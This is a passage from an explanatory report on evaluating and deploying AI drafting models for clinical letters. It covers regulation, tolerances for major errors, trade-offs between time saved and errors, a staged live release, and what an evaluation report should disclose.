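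According to the Auditor General of Ontario, guidance from April 2025 tells health organisations in England to use only note-takers that have passed a safety assessment and are registered with the medicines regulator as Class I medical devices. Class I is the lowest-risk class, and manufacturers generally declare their own compliance. Vendors must also meet clinical requirements on accuracy, but NHS England sets no standard for measuring the error rate.

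Stoiacovici and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act classifies health AI systems by risk but doesn't cover clinicians who use a public chatbot on their own initiative. In their survey, 89% of regular users drafted with ChatGPT. Nobody had tested those drafts for the hospital, so the clinician's reading was the only check.

Courts regulate what lawyers file rather than the tools they use to draft it, so a lawyer can use a tool with any error rate but is responsible for every invented case in the filing. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal claims rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it. Some judges also require lawyers to disclose their use of AI or confirm that they have checked the citations.

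None of these rules sets an acceptable number of major errors or specifies how many documents a buyer should check. A hospital can comply with all of them and still not know whether its model makes 10 major errors a year or 500.

### Deploying now or waiting

The case for deploying now depends on how often clinicians' own letters contain dangerous errors. If the rate is 0.8%, as it was for physicians' records in the poisoning study, the group already sends about 400 such letters a year. Allowing only ten a year with the model would set a standard 40 times stricter than the one its doctors meet. If the group asked only that the model do no worse than the doctors, and signatories caught a third of its errors, about 250 clean letters would be enough, and the group already has 300.

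That argument depends on the reviewers having found everything. With the earlier corrections for related letters and missed errors, the results from the 300 letters are consistent with as many as about 990 major errors a year in the drafts, about 660 of which those signatories would miss. The 0.8% also comes from another hospital and another kind of document. The group should mix some of its doctors' own letters into the audit, without telling the auditors which are which, and use the error rate in those letters to set the tolerance.

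Delaying deployment also loses staff time that the model could save. In Nakano and Imura's study, the median time to write a rehabilitation summary fell from 23 minutes to 10, and they estimate the saving at about 12 minutes after allowing for differences between therapists. If the model saved as much time on each discharge letter, the group would gain 10,000 hours a year. Lijo suggests dividing the time saved by the number of extra errors that get through. With 150 extra major errors a year, the model would save time overall only if each error took less than about 67 hours of work to put right. With ten extra errors, the limit would be 1,000 hours each. A wrong dose of a blood thinner that causes a stroke creates far more than 67 hours of work, in addition to the harm to the patient.

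The time saving is also uncertain. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 17 doctors wrote documents for six simulated eye patients. Editing AI drafts was about a minute faster than writing from scratch for discharge summaries but nearly a minute slower for referral letters, and neither difference was statistically significant. Quality is a better reason to deploy. Edited drafts of referral letters scored 8.0 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for letters written from scratch and 5.3 for unedited drafts. But an average score is a poor guide to rare, severe errors, as *Beyond accuracy and time saved* warns.

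There is also evidence for waiting. In the Veterans Health Administration study described earlier, 18 clinicians also wrote up the visits, and 30 raters scored all the notes without knowing who had written them. The clinicians' notes scored higher in every case, according to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). However, the AI notes were unedited, so the result is stronger evidence against skipping the review than against using the tools.

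Waiting is a poor choice if the group learns nothing in the meantime. Unsigned drafts let it learn about the model at no risk to patients, but only live use can show how signatories behave after months of good drafts. A small live release alongside a larger number of unsigned drafts is therefore better than full deployment or a ban. Based on 300 clean letters, the group could justify about 65 live letters a week if signatories catch 70% of major errors, and about 30 if they catch a third.

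### What an evaluation report should disclose

Besides the details about reviewers listed earlier, a report on a drafting model should state:

- the exact versions of the model, prompt and template, and the dates of the test
- how the evaluators chose the documents, which kinds they left out, how many patients or cases the documents covered, and whether anyone had used them to tune the product
- the number of documents checked and the number with at least one major error, with omissions counted separately and "major" defined
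- the upper bound and its confidence level, before and after correcting for related documents and missed errors
- the share of major errors that signatories are assumed to catch, and the evidence for it
- the number of uncorrected major errors a year that the buyer will tolerate, and who set it
- how often the evaluators looked at the results, and the stopping rule they chose beforehand
- which changes to the product restart the count, and how many documents the buyer will keep checking after release
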